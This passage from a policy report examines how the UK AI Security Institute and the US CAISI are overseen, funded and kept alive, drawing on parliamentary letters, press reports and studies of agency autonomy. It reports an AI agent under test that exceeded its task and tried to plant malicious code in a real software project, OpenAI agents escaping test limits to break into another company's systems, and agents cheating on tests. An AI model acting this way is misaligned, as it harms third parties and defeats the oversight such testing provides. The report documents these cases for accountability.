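On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, published a letter complaining to de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He wanted a date in a week when Parliament was sitting and an answer by 15 September, and he copied the letter to Narayan.

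The institute should have answered MPs before September, since arranging a meeting takes little staff time and it could respond to a developer within days. It had some excuses, as the government had changed in July, its department had closed, and one of its tests had gone badly wrong. It had also changed directors since June, when Adam Beaumont, a former head of AI at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was still in charge on an interim basis.

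The complaint worked, and two weeks later the committee, by now renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee to match the new department, announced in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) that it had invited the institute and four developers to a public session. At the session on 13 October, according to the witness list in the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), MPs first heard from four people, including Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, and then from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. De Zoete appeared last, alongside the most senior official at the Cabinet Office and a director general from the business department.

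That order let MPs put the critics' evidence to the companies and then ask the institute about both. Seating de Zoete between two senior officials was less helpful. By convention, civil servants who appear before a committee speak on behalf of their ministers, so he was not free to say, for instance, that the institute needed powers the government had not offered. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne's main complaint was that ministers had "still not decided how or when" to act, which senior officials had admitted at the session. The committee's report the following month listed the lack of statutory powers over access to models among ten gaps in British law.

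A second committee, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had also written to Narayan on 4 September. It asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into another company's systems. The science minister's reply two weeks later dealt with Clifford's conflict of interest and left these questions to Narayan, as McDonald explained. With two committees and two departments involved, many people are entitled to question AISI, but it is easier for each of them to assume that someone else is following up.

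### Who answered for the July incident

In July 2026 an AI agent that AISI was testing went beyond its task and tried to get malicious code into a real software project on the internet. According to *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), AISI detected the problem itself, stopped all related work, investigated and published the results. AISI reported that no harm had resulted. In October it published the replayed tests, and Anthropic published its own assessment, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

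Narayan answered to Parliament for the incident in a written statement on 7 September, the same day as Byrne's complaint. He discussed it together with similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and acknowledged that the institute had deliberately given its agent internet access. He said existing security practices, combined with comprehensive monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented all the incidents. The institute was now restricting internet access, monitoring its tests in real time and strengthening the barriers around them, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre.

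That account was fairly candid and came within about two months, though no British law required anyone to report such an incident. AISI asks companies to be open about their failures, and it would have lost a good deal of credibility by hiding its own.

Accountability was weaker for the people responsible. Narayan did not say in the written statement who had approved a test with open internet access and inadequate monitoring, or whether anyone had objected. MPs cannot question a minister on the spot about a written statement. They could not question the institute in public until October, and its director by then may not have been the person in charge when the test was designed. The institute also carried out the investigation itself.

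In 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility released its forecast too early, and its chair resigned over it within days. A resignation would not necessarily have been the right outcome at AISI, which exists to find out what dangerous models do. Punishing the first serious mistake there might teach staff to run safer, less informative tests. But the budget office had a board whose members did not work for its chair, and a committee that knew it was responsible for asking what had gone wrong. AISI has a chair, a vice-chair and an advisory board, none of which has a legal duty to investigate the institute or report to Parliament when something goes wrong.

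## The US centre for testing AI models, without a statute or a settled director

The American counterpart of the AI Security Institute (AISI) also has no statute, and it has fared worse than AISI since the administration that created it left office. President Joe Biden's administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Donald Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The centre still tests new models, but it lost two directors in 2026 and publishes less than it did. Former officials say it has also begun to answer informally to the White House.

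### A small laboratory in the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023 at Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The centre originated in an executive order from that year (Axios, 2026, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*), so Congress did not have to vote on it. The department put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models, but no law required them to.

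NIST gave the centre a technical reputation that a new office in the White House would have lacked. NIST's work on evaluating AI began under the first Trump administration, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and this made the centre harder to dismiss as a Democratic project. In a June 2026 request that the White House let NIST's experts publish, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote that they had become a trusted resource for American AI companies (Budd 2026). The centre's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead a team at OpenAI that worked on making models behave as intended. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that many people considered the centre's technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

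The centre was also subject to the usual controls on a federal agency, including civil service hiring rules. It could avoid some hiring and buying by working with outside organisations. A March presentation by NIST (2026) lists research agreements with METR and SecureBio, which test AI models, and with Carnegie Mellon University and others. These agreements let the centre use private tests and data that it would otherwise have had to build or buy.

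No statute sets out the centre's duties, so a commerce secretary can change its name, purpose and leadership. Members of Congress have drafted bills to set out those duties in law. The centre's position within NIST also gives it little political weight, because its director reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the commerce secretary, rather than directly to the president.

### Ten million dollars or fifteen

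Published figures for the centre's budget differ because some include a loan. According to a letter from members of the U.S. House (2026), Congress's latest appropriation gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which the centre got $10 million. Transformer put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, which included part of a $10 million loan that the centre was spreading over two years. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for updating government technology.

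Comparisons with Britain differ for the same reason. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put the centre's allocation at about one-eighth of AISI's budget, while Transformer said that AISI had almost six times the centre's funding. The two reports imply similar British budgets, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million. The $10 million figure is a better guide to what the centre can rely on, because the loan runs out after two years and Congress has to renew the rest.

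Transformer also reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff as the centre. AISI says it had over 100 technical staff by June 2026, which suggests that the centre has a few dozen people. That is a small team for a country whose companies build most of the leading models. By August even OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

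### The first new name and the two directors

Much of what happened to the centre after Trump took office is known only from people who would not give their names:

| Date | On the record | From unnamed sources, or unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The commerce secretary renames the centre | |
| April 2026 | The Commerce Department names Chris Fall as director | The White House forced out Collin Burns, the first choice, after four days |
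| May 2026 | The centre announces testing agreements with three companies | The department removes the details from its website and gives no reason |
| June 2026 | An executive order sets up classified testing of AI models' hacking abilities | Officials tell the centre to pause its public assessments |
| July 2026 | Fall resigns, and the head of NIST becomes acting director | Fall's appointment was always temporary |
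| Autumn 2026 | The centre starts using its second new name | White House officials take a larger part in running it |

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, attacked the previous approach when he announced the first renaming, saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But he left the centre in NIST and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed this as a continuation of the core mission under a new name. His group wanted the testing to continue, so it had a reason to see the change favourably.

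The centre's work suggests he was largely right at the time. By March 2026 its stated priorities included promoting American AI at home and abroad and tracking competition with China. Its researchers were also studying how attackers can hijack AI agents and how agents cheat on tests, which are both safety problems even if the centre doesn't call them that.

In April 2026 the department chose Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead the centre. It replaced him almost immediately with Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still being onboarded. Axios reported that he was pushed out after four days in the job. The two accounts differ on whether he had started.

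The reason is less certain. Transformer reported that the White House had stepped in, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. That is plausible, because Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had called the company a supply chain risk. There was also a reasonable argument against Burns, since he would have been testing the models of a company he had just left. But the department did not give that reason, and it presumably knew where he worked when it chose him.

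Fall held the post for three months. A Commerce spokesperson confirmed his resignation on 20 July, according to Axios' *Scoop*, and an unnamed official said the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary. The department had not mentioned this in April, when its spokesman called Fall the "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) describes his long career in government research, which would have suited either a temporary or a permanent director. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cites reports in a letter to Lutnick that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns, but in Fall's case the department has confirmed only a resignation.

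Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as the centre's acting director. The department expected to announce a permanent replacement within weeks, but the centre still had none in early November. A slow appointment need not signal hostility, as the long search for a new chair of Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility showed. But that office's work is protected by statute during a vacancy, while the centre spent those months with neither a statute nor a permanent leader who could argue with the White House over publication.

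### A missing web page and a halt to publication

On 5 May 2026 Axios reported that new agreements with AI companies allowed the centre to test their models before and after release. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to supply versions with few or no safeguards, and Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. Testers need such versions to find out what a model can do once someone gets past its safeguards.

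Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the three new agreements, which made it harder for outsiders to check what the companies had promised. The removal did not itself cancel the agreements, and Transformer's sources said in July that testing was continuing.

The halt to publication followed an executive order of 2 June. According to Budd's summary, the order called for a classified process to measure how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. It assigned the work to the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence, and the agency that protects civilian infrastructure from hackers. The head of the NSA would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Budd mentions no role for the centre, which already led a taskforce on the national security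 risks of AI that included both agencies.

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the order took effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. No published instruction confirms the Journal's report, but members of both parties have treated it as true. On 26 June Budd wrote to two White House officials, asking them to let the centre publish as much as possible. On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to justify the halt, the missing web page and the changes of director. Khanna's letter relies on the Journal and Transformer for these events, so it does not independently confirm them.

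The halt did not cover everything. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but the list of publications kept by NIST shows several items from after June:

- An assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, which came out on 17 July.
- A joint assessment with AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, also in July.
- An assessment of GLM-5.3, which its Chinese developer released in mid-August.
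- Guidance, under the centre's newest name, on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI.
- Draft advice on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not, open for comment until February 2027.

All the assessments of individual models in this group are of Chinese models. One innocent explanation is that anyone can download and test these three models, so a public report reveals little, whereas the centre sees unreleased American models under agreements that provide for sharing results confidentially. A detailed account of what an unreleased model can do might also help an attacker. The pattern is equally consistent with a government wanting to embarrass foreign companies and protect its own.

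Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan required the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions or censor their answers, and to publish the results "as appropriate". The centre had already reported on how DeepSeek's models advanced the party's narratives. But according to a press report cited by Khanna, its latest assessments of Chinese models leave this subject out. Secrecy about hacking does not explain the omission, and nobody has given a reason for it.

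Budd thought that publication helped researchers build on the centre's work and warned American businesses away from insecure Chinese models. He also supported the NSA's new role, so he saw classified testing and public reporting as compatible. The government already does both in other fields, and the Associated Press pointed out that it publishes the results of its crash tests on new cars. It should be able to do both for AI by publishing the general finding and withholding the details of an attack, as AISI often does.

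### The decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

By July 2026 the administration had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. An evaluation body exists largely to inform such decisions, but Transformer's account suggests that the centre played only a marginal role in these.

The Commerce Department formally decided to block Anthropic's models, but according to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle among people the president listened to. They included Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, treasury secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick, whose department contains the centre, seems to have had less influence than the others.

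The centre apparently tested the model a few days before Anthropic had to take it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But Politico named seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions of Mythos, and none were from the centre. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company to restore access.

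Much of this comes from unnamed sources, and private advice leaves little public record. The companies' published documents on these models also support Transformer's view, because they list several weaknesses that AISI found and none from the centre. This comparison may be a little unfair, since the centre shares some results confidentially and the companies decide which ones to mention.

Neither the centre nor AISI can block a model, so the centre's lack of legal powers cannot fully explain its weakness. AISI had more money and staff, and closer links with its country's cybersecurity agency and head of government. The American centre had comparable expertise, but its director had to compete with cabinet members and presidential advisers who could speak to Trump directly.

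In September the White House asked that American officials see new models before AISI did. This made American testing more important, but it did not necessarily give the centre more influence, because the NSA and other agencies could also have done the work.

### Reporting to the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an October 2026 report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around when Burns lost the job.

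The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to avoid repercussions for people still working there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. These reports may describe the same change at different stages, but neither establishes that the administration has formally moved anyone.

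The letters from Congress offer some support. In June, four months before The Information's story, Budd addressed his request to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied in Lutnick. He evidently believed that the two White House officials could decide what the centre published. In August Khanna wrote about the same halt and held Lutnick responsible. If two members of Congress cannot agree on whom to ask, accountability in Bovens's sense is already weakened. An informal arrangement makes this worse, because the department can attribute the order to the White House, which can reply that the centre belongs to the department.

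Critics fear that officials close to the president could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make AI policy. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result. Suppressing a report would be easier than altering one and harder to detect, because outsiders might not know the report existed.

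Others think that moving closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House official quoted by The Information similarly said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change. The export controls on Anthropic's models support this argument, because the centre's place inside NIST had kept it independent of the White House but left it easy to ignore. AISI's experience also suggests that a body can have someone at the centre of government and still publish unwelcome findings.

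The argument about prominence is stronger than the one about money, because Congress sets the centre's allocation, which was still $10 million when the Associated Press reported on the new arrangement. Prominence would be useful, but it depends on what the White House wants from the centre, as Peru's tax agency found when President Fujimori's priorities changed. A formal move could also make the centre's records harder to obtain, since the administration already argues that DOGE's place in the president's office exempts its files from freedom of information law.

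As a compromise, the centre could brief the White House directly while NIST kept the final say over the centre's methods and publications. The reports do not say whether anyone has considered this. Without a permanent director, the centre is in a weak position to ask for it.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the outside auditors

Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The centre's second new name came from this general change in vocabulary, so it is little evidence of what the administration thinks of the centre, unlike the first renaming, which dropped the word "safety" and signalled a change of attitude.

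On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. He has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so the report should appear in February 2027. The Force began work in mid-October by telling AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

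This gives several officials and agencies some claim on the centre's work. Lutnick's department employs its staff, Kratsios and Cairncross reportedly help to manage it, the NSA plays a leading role in the classified tests, and Clayton coordinates policy. If one of them wants to suppress a finding, the centre might find an ally among the others. More probably, they will all ask for its results without feeling responsible for its budget.

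The administration has meanwhile turned to AI companies to check themselves. In September Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary agreement. On 3 December his task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They set deadlines for four of the agreement's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards should follow in January.

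Outside auditors could do some checks that a few dozen officials have no time for, such as reviewing how a company supervises its own systems from month to month. But a company that hires its auditor can also replace it, so the auditor has the same reasons to be lenient as a public tester that depends on voluntary access, and also has a fee to lose. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance with the agreement. The centre would be a natural choice to do this, because it already writes guidance on testing and handling incidents and could tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

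### Neither closed nor simply taken over

The centre has lost some staff, but Transformer reported in July that its technical team was still strong, with Christiano among its leaders. Under the agreements that NIST described in March, companies gave the centre early access to their models and permission to attack the models in ways that the usual terms of use forbid. No company is reported to have withdrawn.

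The quality of the published work also seems to have held up. NIST's assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities appeared in the same month as the model and breaks the results down by stage of attack. It reported a score of 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. The centre has also published a finding that favoured a Chinese model. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, NIST (2026) reported that the model appeared more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese models that people can download, but warned that anyone running the model themselves can get round its safeguards. An agency producing only propaganda would probably have left out even this mild praise.

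The centre has kept many of its people and most of its mission and has gained no new powers, unlike the US Digital Service after Trump took it over. It has not faded by losing a veto, as Britain's Government Digital Service did, because it never had one. The change in 2026 was in who could see its findings and who could decide to release them. Before the halt, the centre worked for the government, the companies and the public. It now does much less for the public, but the government and the companies can still get what they want from it.

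Trump's officials had good reasons to keep the centre in this form. A new office would have taken a long time to assemble the same specialists and win the companies' trust. The centre's comparisons with Chinese models also suited a president who wanted to show that America was ahead. AISI survived changes of prime minister for similar reasons. But British ministers found AISI useful partly because it published, while American officials seem to have decided that they could use the centre's findings without publishing them.

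## What large studies find about autonomy, discretion and survival

Case histories of agencies can mislead because people tend to write about the ones that did unusually well or badly. Economists and political scientists have studied some of the same questions using hundreds or thousands of cases, and in a few experiments they chose at random which officials got more freedom. None of this research covers a body that tests AI models, but it gives a better idea than case histories do of when extra freedom improves results and how much a law protects an agency once its opponents take power.

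### Freedom from a slow monitor

The best evidence on purchasing comes from Punjab, Pakistan. Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021) ran an experiment there with 600 officials who bought everyday supplies, such as paper and printer toner, for public offices in 26 districts. The officials normally needed approval from a monitor in the Accountant General's office, who could ask for more documents or delay approval.

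The researchers randomly assigned the officials to four groups. One group got more autonomy, in the form of cash they could spend without prior approval and a limit on the documents a monitor could demand. A second group could earn bonuses for buying cheaply, a third got both, and the fourth worked under the existing rules.

Officials given more autonomy from the monitor who approved their purchases paid 9% less for goods of the same quality. The saving was larger where the monitor tended to hold back approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect on average, but they lowered prices where the monitor approved purchases promptly.

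The experiment had two main limits. The officials bought standard goods, so the researchers could easily compare prices, which is much harder for specialist work such as designing a test for an AI model. The experiment also ended before the change could affect who applied for the job. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the experiment, acknowledges that greater autonomy might attract dishonest officials and recommends combining it with rigorous audits after the purchase.

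### Freedom from competition

A reform in Hungary let public buyers award contracts below a certain value through a procedure that gave them much more discretion than an open auction. Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, matched contracts with the winning firms' accounts and political connections to see who gained.

Many buyers had adjusted the value of their contracts to avoid an auction, as Szucs could tell from the unusual number of contracts just below the limit. Comparing these contracts with those just above the limit would have been misleading, so Szucs used the timing of the reform and a mathematical model of how buyers choose a procedure to isolate the effect of discretion. Discretion raised prices, led buyers to choose less productive contractors, and benefited firms with connections. The size of these effects depends on the model's assumptions, but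 buyers who wanted a good price had little reason to disguise the value of a contract.

*Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) found a pattern similar to Hungary's in Czech construction contracts. The Czech government changed its limits in 2012 and 2016, and contracts were concentrated where buyers could avoid the stricter rules.

The Pakistani and Hungarian results are compatible because officials in Punjab no longer had to wait for a monitor's permission, while those in Hungary no longer had to let suppliers compete openly. Britain's priority lane for protective equipment resembled the Hungarian case, since it operated without competition and favoured suppliers with connections. Pakistan and Hungary differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not prove that removing prior approval is always safe or that removing competition is always harmful.

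### Auditors chosen by the factories they audit

Inspection is a larger part of an evaluation body's work than purchasing, and it was the subject of two experiments in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required many factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client.

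In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories over two years. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Duflo and colleagues also found that the factories then cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report. The researchers made all these changes together, so the experiment cannot show whether the random assignment, the fee or the repeat measurements mattered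 most.

The American AI companies that promised in 2026 to hire outside safety auditors will have much the same arrangement as the Gujarat factories. Assigning auditors to the companies and paying them from a common fund could reduce the problem there too.

The lesson applies less directly to public evaluation bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on developers for access rather than fees, and assigning its testers at random would not change that. Developers can also refuse an audit, whereas the law required the factories to accept one.

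Repeat measurements would be easier to copy. A second team could redo some of an evaluation body's tests, either with the developer's permission or after the model's release, to catch wrong results. Auditors in Gujarat had to report specific readings, so a false number was easy to identify once someone measured again. But AI testers who wanted to avoid offending a developer could skip an awkward test, and repeating the tests they did run would not reveal the omission.

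### Letting inspectors choose their targets

The same researchers also studied the regulator's own inspectors, who could decide which factories to visit. This discretion let them concentrate on the worst polluters, but it could also have let them spare their friends. A common remedy for such favoritism is to choose targets at random.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested this by doubling the inspection rate for some factories and requiring the extra visits to be random. The sample contained 960 factories, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs policy experiments. Compliance rose only slightly.

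The researchers thought the random visits achieved little because they were poorly targeted. When inspectors chose which factories to visit, they went to half of them less than once a year, while those they expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten visits. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as a random one. That figure comes from simulations based on the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that random visits achieved little. The regulator also had poor information about how much each factory polluted, and the researchers thought better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

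This supports giving experienced testers freedom over where to look. AISI deals with only a few leading developers, so its main choice is which dangers to test for in the days available. A fixed list of tests would spend time on abilities that nobody is worried about. But AISI's testers can use their discretion only on what a developer has agreed to show them, whereas the Indian inspectors did not need a factory's consent.

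### Two meanings of autonomy

The experiments concern particular freedoms. Other researchers have asked whether autonomy improves government in general, and their answers seem to conflict.

*Agencification and Public Sector Performance* (Overman and van Thiel, 2016) compared 20 countries and found that moving work from ministries to semi-autonomous agencies had a negative effect on both the output and the efficiency of the public sector. Governments had created many such agencies since the 1980s, usually promising better performance.

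*Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) found that autonomy went with better results in Nigeria's civil service. Independent engineers assessed how much of each of 4,700 public projects, such as construction works, officials had completed, and the researchers surveyed management practices in the organisations responsible. In their 2013 working paper, which covered 63 organisations, an increase in officials' autonomy of one standard deviation (a measure of how much the organisations typically differed from the average) went with an 18% higher completion rate. Closer monitoring and stronger incentives went with lower completion rates.

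The two results differ partly because the researchers meant different things by autonomy. Overman and van Thiel studied the separation of an organisation from its ministry. Rasul and Rogger studied how much freedom officials had in their daily work within an ordinary civil service. Staff at a legally separate agency who need three signatures to buy a laptop can have less of this daily freedom than a ministry team whose manager lets it decide how to do its work.

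The researchers also measured success differently. Dividing a ministry into agencies may help each agency do its own work but make it harder for them to cooperate. The harm from poor coordination would show up in a country's overall performance but not in the completion rate of a single project.

Neither study was an experiment. Countries with struggling public services may have created more agencies to try to improve those services, which would make the agencies look harmful. In Nigeria, good managers may have both trusted their staff and finished their projects, so some of the 18% may reflect good management in general. Officials may also monitor a project more closely because it is already going badly.

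A later comparison is more favourable to agencies. In *The role of agencification*, Cingolani and Fazekas (2020) used detailed administrative records from Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom for 2006 to 2016. They found that value for money improved by an average of 2.8% after governments moved work to agencies, though the effects varied by country and performance measure. They also noted that evidence on performance had developed more slowly than any other part of the subject.

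The case for giving staff more freedom in their daily work is stronger than the case for moving them into a separate agency. The African revenue authorities, whose average effect on tax collection was close to zero, also fit this pattern. An evaluation body may still need some separation for a different reason, to protect its findings from ministers, but none of these researchers measured that protection.

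### How often governments close agencies

Herbert Kaufman's influential 1976 book undercounted closures of government agencies, which political scientists long believed were very rare. Kaufman found that only 15% of the American federal agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973, but his method missed every agency created and closed between those years.

Later researchers avoided this problem by following agencies from their creation:

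- Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, tracked 426 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997.
- Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, examined the 63 federal organisations created in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, as part of the New Deal.
- Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, followed 723 British public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008.
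- James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2015), in *The Politics of Agency Death*, studied British executive agencies, which carry out government services within a department, from 1989 to 2012.

All four used survival models, which estimate the risk that a body closes in a given year if it has lasted until then.

| Study | Effect of political change | Effect of legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | A president from the opposing party raised the yearly risk by about 67% | Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action |
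| Boin and colleagues | No clear effect of an opposing president; some evidence that an opposing House of Representatives raised the risk | No clear effect of creation by law |
| Greasley and Hanretty | No effect of a change in the government's political position since it created the body | Bodies with executive functions, and departments without a minister, had about half the risk of advisory bodies |
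| James and colleagues | Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created | Agencies less dependent on the government budget had some protection |

Lewis found that 251 of the 426 American agencies, or 59%, had closed by the end of 1997. The article gives the share as 62%, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* has the correct figure. Agencies were at greatest risk of closing when the opposing party took control of both the presidency and Congress. Lewis puts the combined increase in risk at 236%, apparently by adding the separate percentages. The effects multiply in this kind of model, which would make the increase about 385%.

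There is good reason to expect a statute to protect an American agency, because Congress has to agree to close it and the committees that wrote the statute and fund the agency may defend it. But Congress may also have chosen to write statutes for agencies that were already popular or important and would have lasted longer anyway. Lewis's method cannot fully separate the two explanations.

The New Deal organisations are a useful check because they all began under the same president, during the same economic crisis. Only 16 of the 63 still existed in 2007. A Democratic president and Congress closed 83% of those that disappeared, so the party that had created the organisations also ended most of them. Some had finished their work. Relief organisations, for example, became less necessary as unemployment fell.

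New Deal organisations created by law lasted 37 years on average, compared with 23 for the others. The difference was no longer statistically clear after Boin and colleagues allowed for other features. But they had only 63 organisations to compare, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

The same researchers found that some protections worked only later in an organisation's life. Having a board or commission at the top raised the risk of closure for about the first six and a half years and reduced it after that. Being outside any existing department also raised the risk at first, then reduced it after about five and a half years. One possible reason is that a new organisation needs a powerful department to defend it until it has supporters of its own. Two measures of closeness to the president gave opposite results for its effect on survival.

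An official closing date made no clear difference either. Eleven of the New Deal organisations had one, and these lasted almost 22 years on average.

### Why Britain looks different

Greasley and Hanretty expected party politics to matter more in Britain than in America, because a British government with a majority can usually close any public body it likes. But they found almost no effect. Right-wing governments closed more bodies when public debt was at ordinary levels, but they were no more likely to close those their opponents had created.

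They suggest several explanations. Parties may hold back because they expect to lose power eventually and do not want the other side to retaliate. Public bodies may also adjust to a new government's wishes just enough to avoid closure. The second possibility is worrying for an evaluation body, which could survive by giving up some of the independence that made it valuable.

A body's purpose mattered more to its survival than who had created it. Regulators had about half the yearly risk of being closed that bodies representing groups such as consumers had, perhaps because closing a regulator would alarm investors. Bodies set up to provide expertise had a risk only about a quarter lower than the representative bodies, and the evidence for this difference was weaker. An AI evaluation body is closer to an expert body than to a regulator.

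These results don't cover units inside departments, such as AISI. They also end in 2008, two years before a new coalition government reviewed Britain's public bodies.

The agencies that James and colleagues examined resemble AISI more closely, because they belonged to departments. The results suggest that a new minister can endanger an agency even if the same party stays in power. New ministers wanted to make their mark, especially when an agency attracted a lot of media attention. The Government Digital Service similarly lost authority under ministers from the same party as its patron.

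Among these agencies, those that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and the replacements performed no better. Usefulness may still matter, because an agency can meet its official targets without giving a minister anything the minister wants. But it is risky for a technical body to assume that good work will be enough to keep it open.

### The chance of lasting ten years

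Yearly risks sound small, but they add up. If an agency has the same risk of closing every year, *h*, its chance of surviving *n* years is:

*(1 − h)ⁿ*

Lewis's main model covers 251 closures in 6,477 agency-years, where one agency-year is one agency existing for one year. That is an average closure risk of 3.9% a year. At that rate, an agency has a 67% chance of surviving ten years.

This average mixes good and bad political conditions. A president from the opposing party was in office for about 46% of the agency-years, and raised the risk by 67%. If *f* is the yearly risk under a friendly president, then:

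*0.54f + 0.46 × 1.67f = 3.9%*

Solving this gives a risk of about 3.0% a year under a friendly president and 4.9% under an opposing one. An agency that spends ten years under friendly presidents has a 74% chance of surviving (0.97 to the tenth power). If opposing presidents hold office for the last six of those years, the chance falls to 65%.

Legal form can be added with one more assumption. Suppose that half of the agency-years belonged to agencies created by statute, and that the others had twice their risk. Lewis does not report this proportion, so the last two rows of the table are only illustrative:

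| | Friendly president for ten years | Opposing president after four years | Opposing president for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies | 74% | 65% | 60% |
| Created by statute | 82% | 76% | 72% |
| Created by executive action | 67% | 57% | 51% |

On these assumptions, an agency with a statute and an opposing president is more likely to survive the decade than one with a friendly president and no statute. But some of the statute's apparent benefit may come from the kind of agency that Congress chooses to protect.

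The calculation is probably too optimistic about new agencies, because it assumes that the risk of closure stays the same as agencies age. At a constant 3.9% a year, about 38% of agencies would close within 12 years, but Lewis found that 49% did, according to Boin and colleagues. New Deal organisations also had only a slightly better than even chance of lasting ten years.

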